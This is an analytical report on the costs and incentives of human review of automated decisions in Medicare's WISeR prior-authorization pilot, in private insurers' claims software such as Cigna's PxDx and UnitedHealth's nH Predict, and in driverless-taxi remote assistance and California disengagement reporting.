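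The required clinician is a stronger safeguard in principle, because a professional has to put their judgement behind each refusal. But the company gains $225 when the clinician agrees with a proposed refusal that then stands, and loses money when the clinician approves the request instead. Most firms have to pay more for attentive reviewers, and they have no commercial reason to do so when that attention reduces their income.

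Of these checks, only audits can find a wrong refusal when the doctor and patient have given up. In the example, a wrong refusal that stands is worth $195 more to the company than an approval. If auditors look at one refusal in 50, the penalty for each wrong one they find has to be at least $9,750 to cancel that gain, so merely taking back the $225 would achieve little. CMS can also withhold other payments, demand a corrective plan or remove a company from the pilot, and the prospect of losing a contract that could last six years may well outweigh a few hundred dollars per case. How strongly that prospect deters wrong refusals depends on how many files CMS audits and how it treats the errors it finds. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reported in June that Democratic lawmakers were still pressing the agency for data.

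CMS also added a rule that works against the companies' interest. Doctors who make at least ten requests and have at least 90% of them approved become exempt from review for a year or more, with the first exemptions due in July 2026. A company may exempt doctors with lower approval rates but can't require a rate above 90%. In the example, reviewing a doctor's requests remains profitable until the approval rate passes about 97%, provided that the refusals stand, so without the rule a company would keep reviewing doctors who hardly ever request anything inappropriate. The exemption also gives companies a reason to refuse requests from doctors near the threshold. A doctor with two refusals in 20 requests qualifies, but a third refusal would keep that doctor under review and let the company earn income from future refusals. There is no evidence that any company has acted on this incentive.

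Under the older arrangement, CMS pays its regular contractors what their reviews cost, as GAO notes, so they gain nothing by refusing claims but also have little reason to look hard for waste. Paying reviewers a flat fee for each decision, with a deduction for every wrong approval or refusal that an audit found, would remove the incentive to refuse, but it would need many more audits.

### The first three months

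Most of the early problems were with getting any decision at all. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March for records of the pilot. Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes letters released in October in which CMS challenged four of the six companies within weeks of the launch.

On February 6, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases in New Jersey were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Two weeks later, it told Innovaccer that the online portal for Ohio was still not working, although the agency had already extended the deadline by a month. It demanded a corrective plan and threatened to withhold payments. On February 27, it wrote to Zyter after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients in Arizona. In March, it wrote to Virtix about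 blank or incomplete decision letters in Washington and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the rules.

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical faults and a short start-up period, since it had joined about a month after the others. It said its clinical reviews were unaffected. The release contained no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

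The rushed launch that the companies describe explains the backlogs better than greed does, because a company earns nothing from a request until it makes a decision. Still, the payment formula gave the companies little reason to hire extra staff to clear the queue, since it was patients and doctors who had to wait, and a bad timeliness score could reduce the payment by at most a tenth.

A company can also fail by approving too much, as Innovaccer's plan for the launch shows. About a month beforehand, according to records that EFF released in September, the company warned CMS that its software would not be ready and said it would approve every request automatically until it was. Innovaccer would earn nothing from refusals during that time, and Medicare would pay for any wasteful care that was approved. Patients still had to wait. In March, doctors in Ohio complained about long delays, and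 one reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that goes on the bill.

The records contain few figures on refusals by company. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Reviewers in Texas refused 38% of requests in the first round, based on the Washington Post figures. Private Medicare Advantage plans approve 92% of requests nationally, but they review many kinds of treatment. WISeR covers services that the government already suspects are overused, so it should refuse more often if that suspicion is right. The totals alone aren't enough to tell whether a high refusal rate means the companies are finding waste or turning away patients who qualify. Finding out would require a fresh review of a random sample of the refused files.

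Little is known outside the companies about the software, including how it was trained and how often its recommendations are wrong.

### What happened to patients

The most detailed account of delays comes from Washington. The Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *Snapshot Report* published a survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association in April. Approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks, and hospitals had added staff to handle the paperwork. The association itself says that patients are waiting two to four times longer. Hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses to pay, and Washington was the state where Virtix refused most requests, so the survey may not be typical of the pilot. It does show that the extra work fell on hospitals and the delays on patients.

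*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who travels two and a half hours to a clinic each quarter for an epidural injection. In February he arrived and learned that he needed approval first. He got the injection on a second trip about a month later. The two trips took ten hours of driving, and the clinic then wanted him to come back to fill out a form. In the Ohio feedback, doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited. Because these reports came from people who chose to answer a survey, they can't show how common such cases were.

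A broader comparison suggests that many patients went without treatment, at least for a time. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports a study of electronic health records from the first six months. Patients in the six states received epidural steroid injections 15% less often than trends in the rest of the country would predict, and use of the other services studied was nearly 20% lower. The gap was widest in the first three months and narrowed in the next three. Some of the early drop may have been treatment that backlogs delayed until spring, but the published figures don't separate postponed treatments from abandoned ones.

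Part of the drop may also come from doctors who never requested approval. If the paperwork discourages them from asking, Medicare saves the full cost of the treatment, because the reviewing company gets no share when there is no request. Michael Barnett, one of the study's authors, thinks doctors may be adapting quickly, and questions whether the extra work is worthwhile if it changes little about who gets care. The lead author, Hannah Neprash, says the researchers can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

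The agency's letters don't answer that question either. As Hanson points out, they don't establish that patients lost care they needed or show how individual patients fared. To find out, somebody would have to follow patients who were refused care and compare their pain, later treatment and complications with those of similar patients elsewhere. The residual error that matters most here is the number of wrong refusals that stood, which is unknown.

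Delays would matter more if the pilot grew. A planning document from June 2025, among the records that EFF obtained, lists possible additions such as cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Waiting for some of these does far more harm than waiting for a routine injection, and a refusal could already have harmed the patient by the time a doctor reverses it two weeks later.

### The fight in Congress

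In May 2026, GAO concluded that the notice launching the pilot was legally a rule, which CMS's parent department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. GAO rejected the department's argument that the notice was only guidance, because it imposed new requirements on doctors and could change the outcome of their claims. GAO also wrote that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It did not rule on whether the companies' refusals were correct.

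Congress can overturn a rule through a special resolution, and Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed one. In July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking it up (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Opposition in the House was less partisan. In June the Republican-led Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. Olsen (2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*) saw this as another sign of lawmakers' concern about delays to care.

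That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead left the pilot running. The temporary law expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents could try to attach a ban to its replacement. Democrats, who have led the attempts to end the pilot, take control of both chambers on January 3.

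## Private insurers: automatic payment, refusals and appeals

A private insurer that refuses a claim keeps the whole amount, whereas the companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot get at most a quarter. The insurer also pays its own reviewers, so automating either payments or refusals can save it money.

### Paying small claims unread

A claim typically passes through two filters before anyone reads it. Fixed rules check whether the policy was in force, whether it covers this kind of loss, and whether the amount is under a limit. A model then estimates how likely the claim is to be false or inflated. Software pays the claims that pass both. The rest go to an adjuster, who investigates them, or, in health insurance, to a nurse and then a doctor.

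Lemonade, a New York company that insures homes, cars and pets, reports in its *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* that the average cost of handling a pet claim fell from $44 in 2021 to $14 in 2025. As a rough estimate, software settles about 68% of pet claims without an employee, assuming that a claim an employee handles still costs $44 and one that software settles costs nothing. The true share is higher if software was already settling some claims in 2021, and lower if employees have become faster.

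Across all its products, Lemonade spent 7% of premiums on handling claims in the third quarter of 2025, down from 13% three years earlier, while the number of claims grew more than 2.5 times, according to Insurance Business' *Lemonade reports record Q3 growth and path toward profitability*. Many larger insurers spend around 9%. Lemonade's premiums roughly doubled over those three years, so its total spending on claims handling hardly rose. Each additional claim adds almost nothing to that spending unless a person has to review it. Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q3 Net Loss of $37.5 Million* (2025) quotes the company telling shareholders that it had turned a variable cost into "a near fixed expense".

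It makes sense for such a firm to pay small claims without review. If we ignore waiting and reviewer error, the cost rule favors this whenever the chance that the insurer doesn't owe the money is less than the review cost divided by the size of the claim. If a review costs $44, the firm can pay a $200 claim without review when that chance is below 22%, and a $2,000 claim when it is below 2.2%.

Refusals are riskier for the firm, because the customer notices them. Lemonade's average customer pays $414 a year, of which about $120 is left after claims and the policy's other direct costs. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $200 claim and drives the customer away gains $200 once but loses $120 a year, so it is worse off within two years. Having an employee read the proposed refusals costs little and helps prevent such losses. Health insurers have less reason to fear losing customers, because the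 customer's employer has often chosen the plan and leaving is difficult.

Low claims-handling costs don't show that an insurer's decisions are right. Lemonade paid out 64% of premiums in claims in 2025, down from 73% the year before, and attributes the drop mainly to better pricing and selection of risks. Wrongful refusals would also lower that percentage.

### PxDx and the five-cent refusal

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used to pay many small claims without reading them for the same reason. Former executives told ProPublica, which investigated the company with The Capitol Forum in 2023, that paying a claim was often cheaper than refusing it, because a refusal required a nurse to screen the claim and a doctor to review it, which could cost a few hundred dollars.

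After 2010, a Cigna team under Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, made claims cheaper to refuse. It drew up a list, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for each illness. Software picked out claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. According to internal records, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that time, which at the average pace is about 40 hours' work.

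A 2014 Cigna presentation shows how this changed whether refusing a claim saved money. The company was then paying every claim for a certain nerve test, which costs a few hundred dollars, without looking at the file. Cigna added the test to the list after estimating that this would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Under the ordinary process, those refusals would have cost more than they saved. At 1.2 seconds each, they would take a doctor about six hours a year. If the doctor's time costs $150 an hour (an invented figure), each refusal costs about five cents.

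Appeals would not have spoiled the saving. Suppose an appeal costs Cigna $300 to process and every appeal succeeds. Refusing the nerve test still pays until about 31% of patients appeal, and Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. The chance that a refusal is wrong doesn't appear in that sum at all. (Some employers fund their own health plans and hire Cigna to run them, in which case the saving goes first to the employer.)

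Nick van Terheyden, a doctor insured by Cigna, was one of the few who appealed. Cigna had refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

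Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody is denied care because it reviews these claims after treatment. The point about care is fair, though a patient who gets an unexpected bill may skip the next test. The nerve-test presentation is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of faster payment, since Cigna was already paying all of those claims. Muney gave a better defense, saying that PxDx found claims the company had every right to refuse, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. If the list is sound, a computer can apply it as well as a doctor can. But then the doctor's signature removes no errors, and *q* equals *p*.

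Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but the distinction makes little difference to the economics. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge dismissed part of the case and accepted that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had refused their treatment. Two named plaintiffs remained by August 24, 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers were still questioning its witnesses. The plaintiffs proposed to ask in late October for permission to represent a class of patients. The court had set the trial for November 30, 2027.

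### nH Predict and the "90% error rate"

UnitedHealth, the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that replace traditional Medicare), faces a similar suit in Minnesota. The suit concerns nH Predict, software from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It forecasts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones. Wendell Potter, a critic of the industry, sets out the allegations in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

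People usually quote a 90% error rate from the suit. The plaintiffs base it on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures applied to 100,000 refusals, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. Nothing would be known about whether the other 99,800 refusals were correct, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%.

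According to Potter, internal documents show that naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict forecast, and that staff who missed this target risked discipline. That gave staff a reason to agree with the software even when they found a mistake, and a bonus for accuracy is unlikely to outweigh the threat of losing their jobs.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, admits that one of the company's affiliates insured Lokken and that it did not cover the care he received after the refusal, but denies almost everything else. The court has dismissed most of the original claims, and the rest are limited to breaches of the plan's own coverage terms, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). In March 2026 the judge ordered UnitedHealth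 to disclose internal records on whether it designed the software to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

One of the plaintiffs' theories is that patients had already paid the review cost *c* through their premiums, whether or not a particular refusal was wrong. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that the premiums paid for a proper review of each claim, and that UnitedHealth charged for the review while substituting nH Predict. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and the case should be ready for trial about a year later.

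### The review that patients have to start

An appeal is a second review that the insurer pays for only if a patient or doctor asks for it. This helps the insurer's reviewers spend their time where it is most useful, because doctors often know which refusals are wrong and the effort of appealing discourages hopeless cases. The arrangement fails when that effort also makes people with good cases give up.

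The fullest figures are in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). (KFF is a health policy research organization.) Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests for approval in 2024, wholly or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, about 470,000, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the ones appealed, at least partly. That left some 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed. How many of them were wrong depends on how they compare with the appealed ones:

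| Assumption about refusals that nobody appealed | Share wrong | Wrong refusals left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong as often as appealed refusals | 81% | 2.9 million |
| Wrong half as often | 40% | 1.5 million |
| Wrong a tenth as often | 8% | 290,000 |

Even on the last assumption, about three wrong refusals stand for every four that an appeal corrects.

The table counts every reversal as a corrected error. KFF points out that some of the original requests may just have lacked a document. In that case the insurer was arguably right to refuse on the evidence it had. But a patient who needs the treatment and doesn't appeal still goes without it, whether the software or the doctor's office was at fault.

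In the newest data, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed. The government doesn't require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so the same calculation isn't possible for 2025. Using 67% in the first row of the table would lower that row's result to 2.4 million.

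The figure in the first row is probably too high, because people choose which refusals to appeal. Suppose an appeal takes an hour of a clerk's time at $30 an hour and fifteen minutes of a doctor's at $150 an hour. These figures are invented, but KFF calls the process complicated and time-consuming. The appeal then costs the practice $67.50 whether it wins or loses. If the practice would earn $90 from the treatment, it should appeal only when its chance of winning is above 75%. It will then win most of its appeals even if the insurer is nearly always right. At $67.50 each, the appeals made in 2024 would have cost doctors and hospitals about $32 million.

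Selection can also work the other way, because a frail patient with nobody to make phone calls for them may have a stronger case than a healthier patient who appeals.

Two inspector general reports on care after a hospital stay show how much the appealed cases vary. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives these figures, together with the average price that traditional Medicare pays for each kind of stay:

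| Type of facility | Average price | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that won approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Across the three kinds of care, people appeal more often when more money is at stake, but they win a smaller share of those appeals. This may be because people are more willing to try an appeal they will probably lose when the sum is large, but three kinds of care are too few to prove it. The pattern also doesn't hold across insurers. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed only 1.6% of refusals and won about half of those appeals, while CVS Health members appealed 19.9% and won more than 90%.

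An insurer may also reverse a refusal that was correct. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's official quality rating. KFF suggests that insurers may prefer to reverse the refusal themselves. The subsidized plans that people buy for themselves on the federal marketplace have no automatic outside review, and their insurers reversed only 43% of appealed refusals in 2025. A reversal rate therefore depends partly on the consequences the insurer faces for upholding a refusal.

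Patients wait whatever the outcome. The first refusal delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many patients owed a daily charge for the hospital bed in the meantime.

As with WISeR, clinicians could estimate the error rate much better by rereading a random sample of refusals. A sample of 1,000 would give an estimate accurate to within about three percentage points and, at $300 a file, would cost $300,000.

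### Requiring a clinician to refuse

California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, lets software approve care but leaves any refusal on medical grounds to a licensed clinician. WISeR has a similar rule. Other states have considered laws on the use of AI in coverage decisions, according to the insurance broker NFP. NFP also cites a Senate report that linked claims software to a surge in refusals to cover care after hospital stays.

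The history of PxDx is a test of this remedy. When Cigna built the system, many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refused it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed every refusal. What such a rule costs the insurer depends on how long the doctor spends, as the nerve test shows, again at $150 an hour:

| Doctor's time per refusal | Cost per refusal | Cost of 17,800 refusals |
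|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | $0.05 | $890 |
| 1 minute | $2.50 | $44,500 |
| 10 minutes | $25 | $445,000 |
| 54 minutes | $135 | $2.4 million |

A doctor's signature costs Cigna almost nothing. If the doctor spent ten minutes on each review and agreed with every refusal, Cigna would still keep most of its $2.4 million. If the doctor stopped three refusals in ten, Cigna would lose another $720,000, so the stopped refusals could cost it more than the doctor's time. Cigna also gave its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, which did little to encourage them to stop any refusals.

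Some states require more than a signature. Maryland requires the insurer's doctor to be objective and flexible in assessing each case, and the state's regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying. California's regulations call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". A review of 1.2 seconds would show up in the insurer's logs, but if a doctor kept a case open for ten minutes without assessing it, the logs would not reveal that.

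If the law forced insurers back to the full process, at a few hundred dollars per refusal, they would presumably resume paying small claims unread, including claims for unnecessary tests, and premiums would cover the waste. Under the cost rule, that is the right result for a $135 claim, because the review costs more than the worst error it could prevent. But the cost of a $300 review would do little to deter an insurer from refusing a $24,000 rehabilitation stay, so the only protection for a patient who needs one is a clinician who reads the file and is free to disagree.

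### Faster approvals

Insurers reply that automation mostly helps patients, because most decisions are approvals. According to California Insider, a CVS Health spokesman said the company approves more than 95% of eligible requests within 24 hours, many of them instantly. KFF found a median response time of about one day for standard requests in 2025, when the legal limit for Medicare Advantage was 14 days, and thinks technology is part of the reason. A group of insurers has pledged to approve more requests in real time by 2027. A median of about a day is quick, but it does not show how long the slowest cases take, and in a KFF poll 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed care in the past two years.

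Insurers also reply that prior authorization curbs waste, and they can point to the government's own use of it. In the 2024 fiscal year, traditional Medicare refused 22.9% of the requests it reviewed, about three times the rate in Medicare Advantage. As with WISeR, a high rate is to be expected because the reviews cover a short list of services prone to overuse. Traditional Medicare's refusals also seem to hold up better on appeal than Medicare Advantage's. In 2022, the last year with comparable figures, 28.7% of appeals against traditional Medicare's refusals succeeded.

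Neither argument justifies automating refusals. Software can immediately approve the nine in ten requests that insurers accept anyway, while a doctor reads the file for each of the rest. At $25 for ten minutes of a doctor's time per file, reviewing all 4.1 million requests refused in 2024 would cost about $100 million, some of which insurers presumably spend already. That is roughly $3 a year for each person in a Medicare Advantage plan.

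## Driverless taxis: remote assistants and disengagement counts

An insurer can leave a doubtful claim in a queue for days, but a driverless taxi that is unsure how to get around a stopped van holds up the traffic behind it if it stops to wait for help. Operators handle such cases through remote assistance, in which a person in an office views the car's camera feeds and gives the car advice. The operator pays that person and bears much of the loss if the car crashes, while passengers and other road users do most of the waiting.

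In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven US companies how their remote assistance works. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the US robotaxi business, gave the fullest reply.

### How a car asks for help

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently continue without help. An available assistant certified for that kind of question answers it or suggests a path. On average this takes seconds. The car keeps driving itself while it waits, and in most cases it resolves the question before the answer arrives. It checks any advice it receives against current conditions and can follow, delay or reject it. In one video Waymo published, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. After responding, the assistant returns to a pool and takes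 the next request from any car.

Remote assistants' tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to finding a way around an obstacle. A more senior team in the US deals with collisions and talks to the police. A remote assistant isn't there to prevent a collision, unlike a person in the driver's seat, who may have to take over within seconds.

At Motional, another of the seven companies, the car proposes a plan and the assistant approves it or suggests a different one. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, because the software has become better at driving around them. That presumably leaves the assistants with harder questions and a higher *q*.

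Unlike a remote assistant, a remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the car from a distance, so a lag in the video can cause a crash. Six of the seven companies say they don't allow remote driving. Tesla allows it as a last resort. Its operators can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move the car out of the way without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool, which prompts a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, Waymo had used it only in training.

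How much trouble a waiting car causes depends on where it waits. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that an Aurora driverless truck would pull safely off the freeway if nobody answered. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wrote that he didn't know what a Waymo does while it awaits help. He argues that a car should count as "level 4" only if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop by itself. Level 4 is the industry's term for a vehicle that needs no human driver within its service area.

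### Fifty-nine cents a ride

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives enough figures for a rough estimate of the labour cost. In mid-February, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time. They served 3,000 cars, which each week gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week (70 × 24 × 7). At an assumed $20 an hour, that costs about $235,000 a week, or $12 million a year.

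| Spread over | Assistants' time | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Each ride | 1.8 minutes | 59 cents |
| Each mile | 11 seconds | 5.9 cents |
| Each car, per week | 3.9 hours | $78 |

The wage in this estimate may be too high, since about half the assistants work in the Philippines. But the estimate leaves out supervisors, offices and training, which every assistant repeats every six months. It also leaves out the roadside crews who retrieve stuck cars and the fares lost while cars stand idle.

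The burden on other people is not counted either. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer got into the Waymo and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that police activity in Las Vegas trapped several Zoox robotaxis, and that the company needed about ten minutes to free them even with remote help.

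Waymo appears to have fewer assistants per car than Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had. Cruise told CNBC in November 2023 that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars requested help every four or five miles. Waymo's figures work out to one assistant for every 43 cars, although some of those cars are parked at any moment.

Waymo has grown since February. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that the company operated in 13 metropolitan areas by September, but Waymo keeps the exact size of its fleets secret. The best later figures cover California, where the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger services. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 4.08 million rides there from July to September and drove 33.3 million miles. Its assistants helped stopped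 cars 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 206 miles.

Assisted stops per mile did not change from the previous quarter. But the share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%, so assisted stops rose from about 3.3 to 4 per 100 rides. If staffing has kept pace with mileage since February, assistants' time now costs about 48 cents per California ride.

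At the California rate, four million miles a week would produce about 20,000 assisted stops. Dividing February's 11,760 hours among them gives 36 minutes, or $12, per stop. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different places and months, but 36 minutes is far longer than the few seconds Waymo says an interaction typically takes. Assistants spend some of that time on cabin checks, collisions and requests from moving cars, and probably spend much of the rest waiting for requests. One more request therefore costs Waymo almost nothing on a quiet evening, but much more during a surge such as the one in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Zoox says that when its assistants are too busy, it may call in more or make fewer taxis available.

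Even $12 is small compared with the cost of a crash. If a collision costs $10,000 (an invented figure), the review adds 0.12 percentage points to the cutoff in the cost rule, compared with 2.5 points in the suitcase example. Whether the car should ask then depends almost entirely on how long everyone waits and how often the assistant is wrong. An operator that ignores other people's waiting has a reason to have its cars ask slightly too often, which fits Waymo's cars asking even when they could confidently proceed.

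### A wrong answer about a school bus

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty Waymo passed a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. Nobody crashed, and the board has not yet determined the cause of the incident.

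Texas officials had already counted at least 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. On January 12 the software did stop the car and send a query to the reviewer, so the remaining error was the reviewer's.

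The car's ability to reject advice was little help here. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But this car had requested assistance because its reading of the signals was uncertain, so it had no confident reading to check the answer against.

The car could also have waited until the bus moved off. Suppose that passing a loading bus with its signals on has one chance in 100,000 of killing a child, and count that loss as $10 million. Passing then costs $100 on average. If the car estimates only a 5% chance that the signals are on, the average cost is still $5, so waiting another minute is cheaper if it costs the drivers behind a dollar or two. Waymo could instead ask a second assistant before acting on a "no". If each assistant is wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases. The actual rate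 would be higher because both would be watching the same video and so would be more likely to make the same mistake.

Waymo says that assistants who make a mistake lose their certification immediately and have to retrain before taking live requests again. It judges assistants on both correctness and handling time, and pressure to answer quickly could make them less accurate.

### Seven companies and no number

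Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote assistants help and how often that help changes what the car does. None would say how often their assistants step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which his office published on March 31.

Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress and growth plans. It also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, since the cars resolve the vast majority themselves. May Mobility said that its rate changes constantly and that companies have no standard way to measure such rates, so the figures could mislead people. Nuro cited security and privacy as well as commercial secrecy, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Aurora said only that the frequency varies.

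Some of this is reasonable, because a rival that knew Waymo's request rate and staffing could work out much of its labour cost. The lack of a standard measure is a weaker excuse, because companies could publish their definitions with their numbers. Waymo's point about requests that resolve themselves is a good argument for also publishing the share of requests in which advice changed the plan. Markey asked for this second figure too.

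The report also criticizes Waymo for being the only one of the seven with assistants abroad. Its assistants in the Philippines need a local driver's license but not an American one. Their connection has a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for assistants in the US. Waymo says that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, and that both delays are about as long as a blink. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. The extra tenth of a second seems unlikely to matter much, because assistants take several seconds to answer and the car keeps control throughout.

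Whether assistants know American traffic rules is a more serious concern, though the school-bus case is poor evidence for it. The report includes questions about whether the assistant had a US license and whether a slow connection was to blame, but the assistant was in Michigan and the bus was standing still.

Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

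### What disengagement reports counted

For more than a decade, California's count of disengagements was the best-known public measure of how much self-driving cars depend on people. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing these cars to report every year how far they had driven and how often automated driving was switched off. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take over at once. For cars without a driver, it counted if safety required someone to deactivate the system.

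A request for remote assistance was therefore not a disengagement, because automated driving stays on while the assistant answers.

A company could improve its disengagement figure without making its cars safer. Suppose its software needs a takeover once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs. After 100,000 miles downtown, it reports 100 disengagements. If it moves half of those miles to the suburbs, it reports 55 with the same software. It could also do its hardest testing in another state, on private roads or in simulation. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) notes that the reports covered none of these. Worst of all, it could tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would lower the count but make the tests more dangerous. Whether safety had required a takeover was also partly a matter of judgement.

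*California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, a copy of a 2020 news article, gives the 2019 disengagement rates as 0.076 per 1,000 miles for Waymo and 0.082 for Cruise. Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into its technology, and Cruise made a similar complaint. In 2023, Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, while Waymo went on expanding. The nearly identical 2019 rates did not predict this difference, though both companies' software had changed a great deal by then.

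The DMV required the reports only under testing permits, and a company needs a deployment permit to charge passengers for driverless rides. The reports therefore never covered commercial service, and they left out more of the driving as the technology moved from testing into daily use. All companies drove a total of about 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. Waymo, the only robotaxi company with a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles there between 2023 and September 2025.

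### The rules of April 2026

The DMV abolished disengagement reports on April 28, 2026. In California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), it says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because they mixed precautionary takeovers with real failures. Companies and others who commented on the draft had asked for a narrower measure, partly to spare themselves the work of reporting routine events. The new rules require several kinds of report:

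| What companies report | Does it cover commercial driverless taxis? |
|---|---|
| System failures | Barely, since they count only when a test driver takes over |
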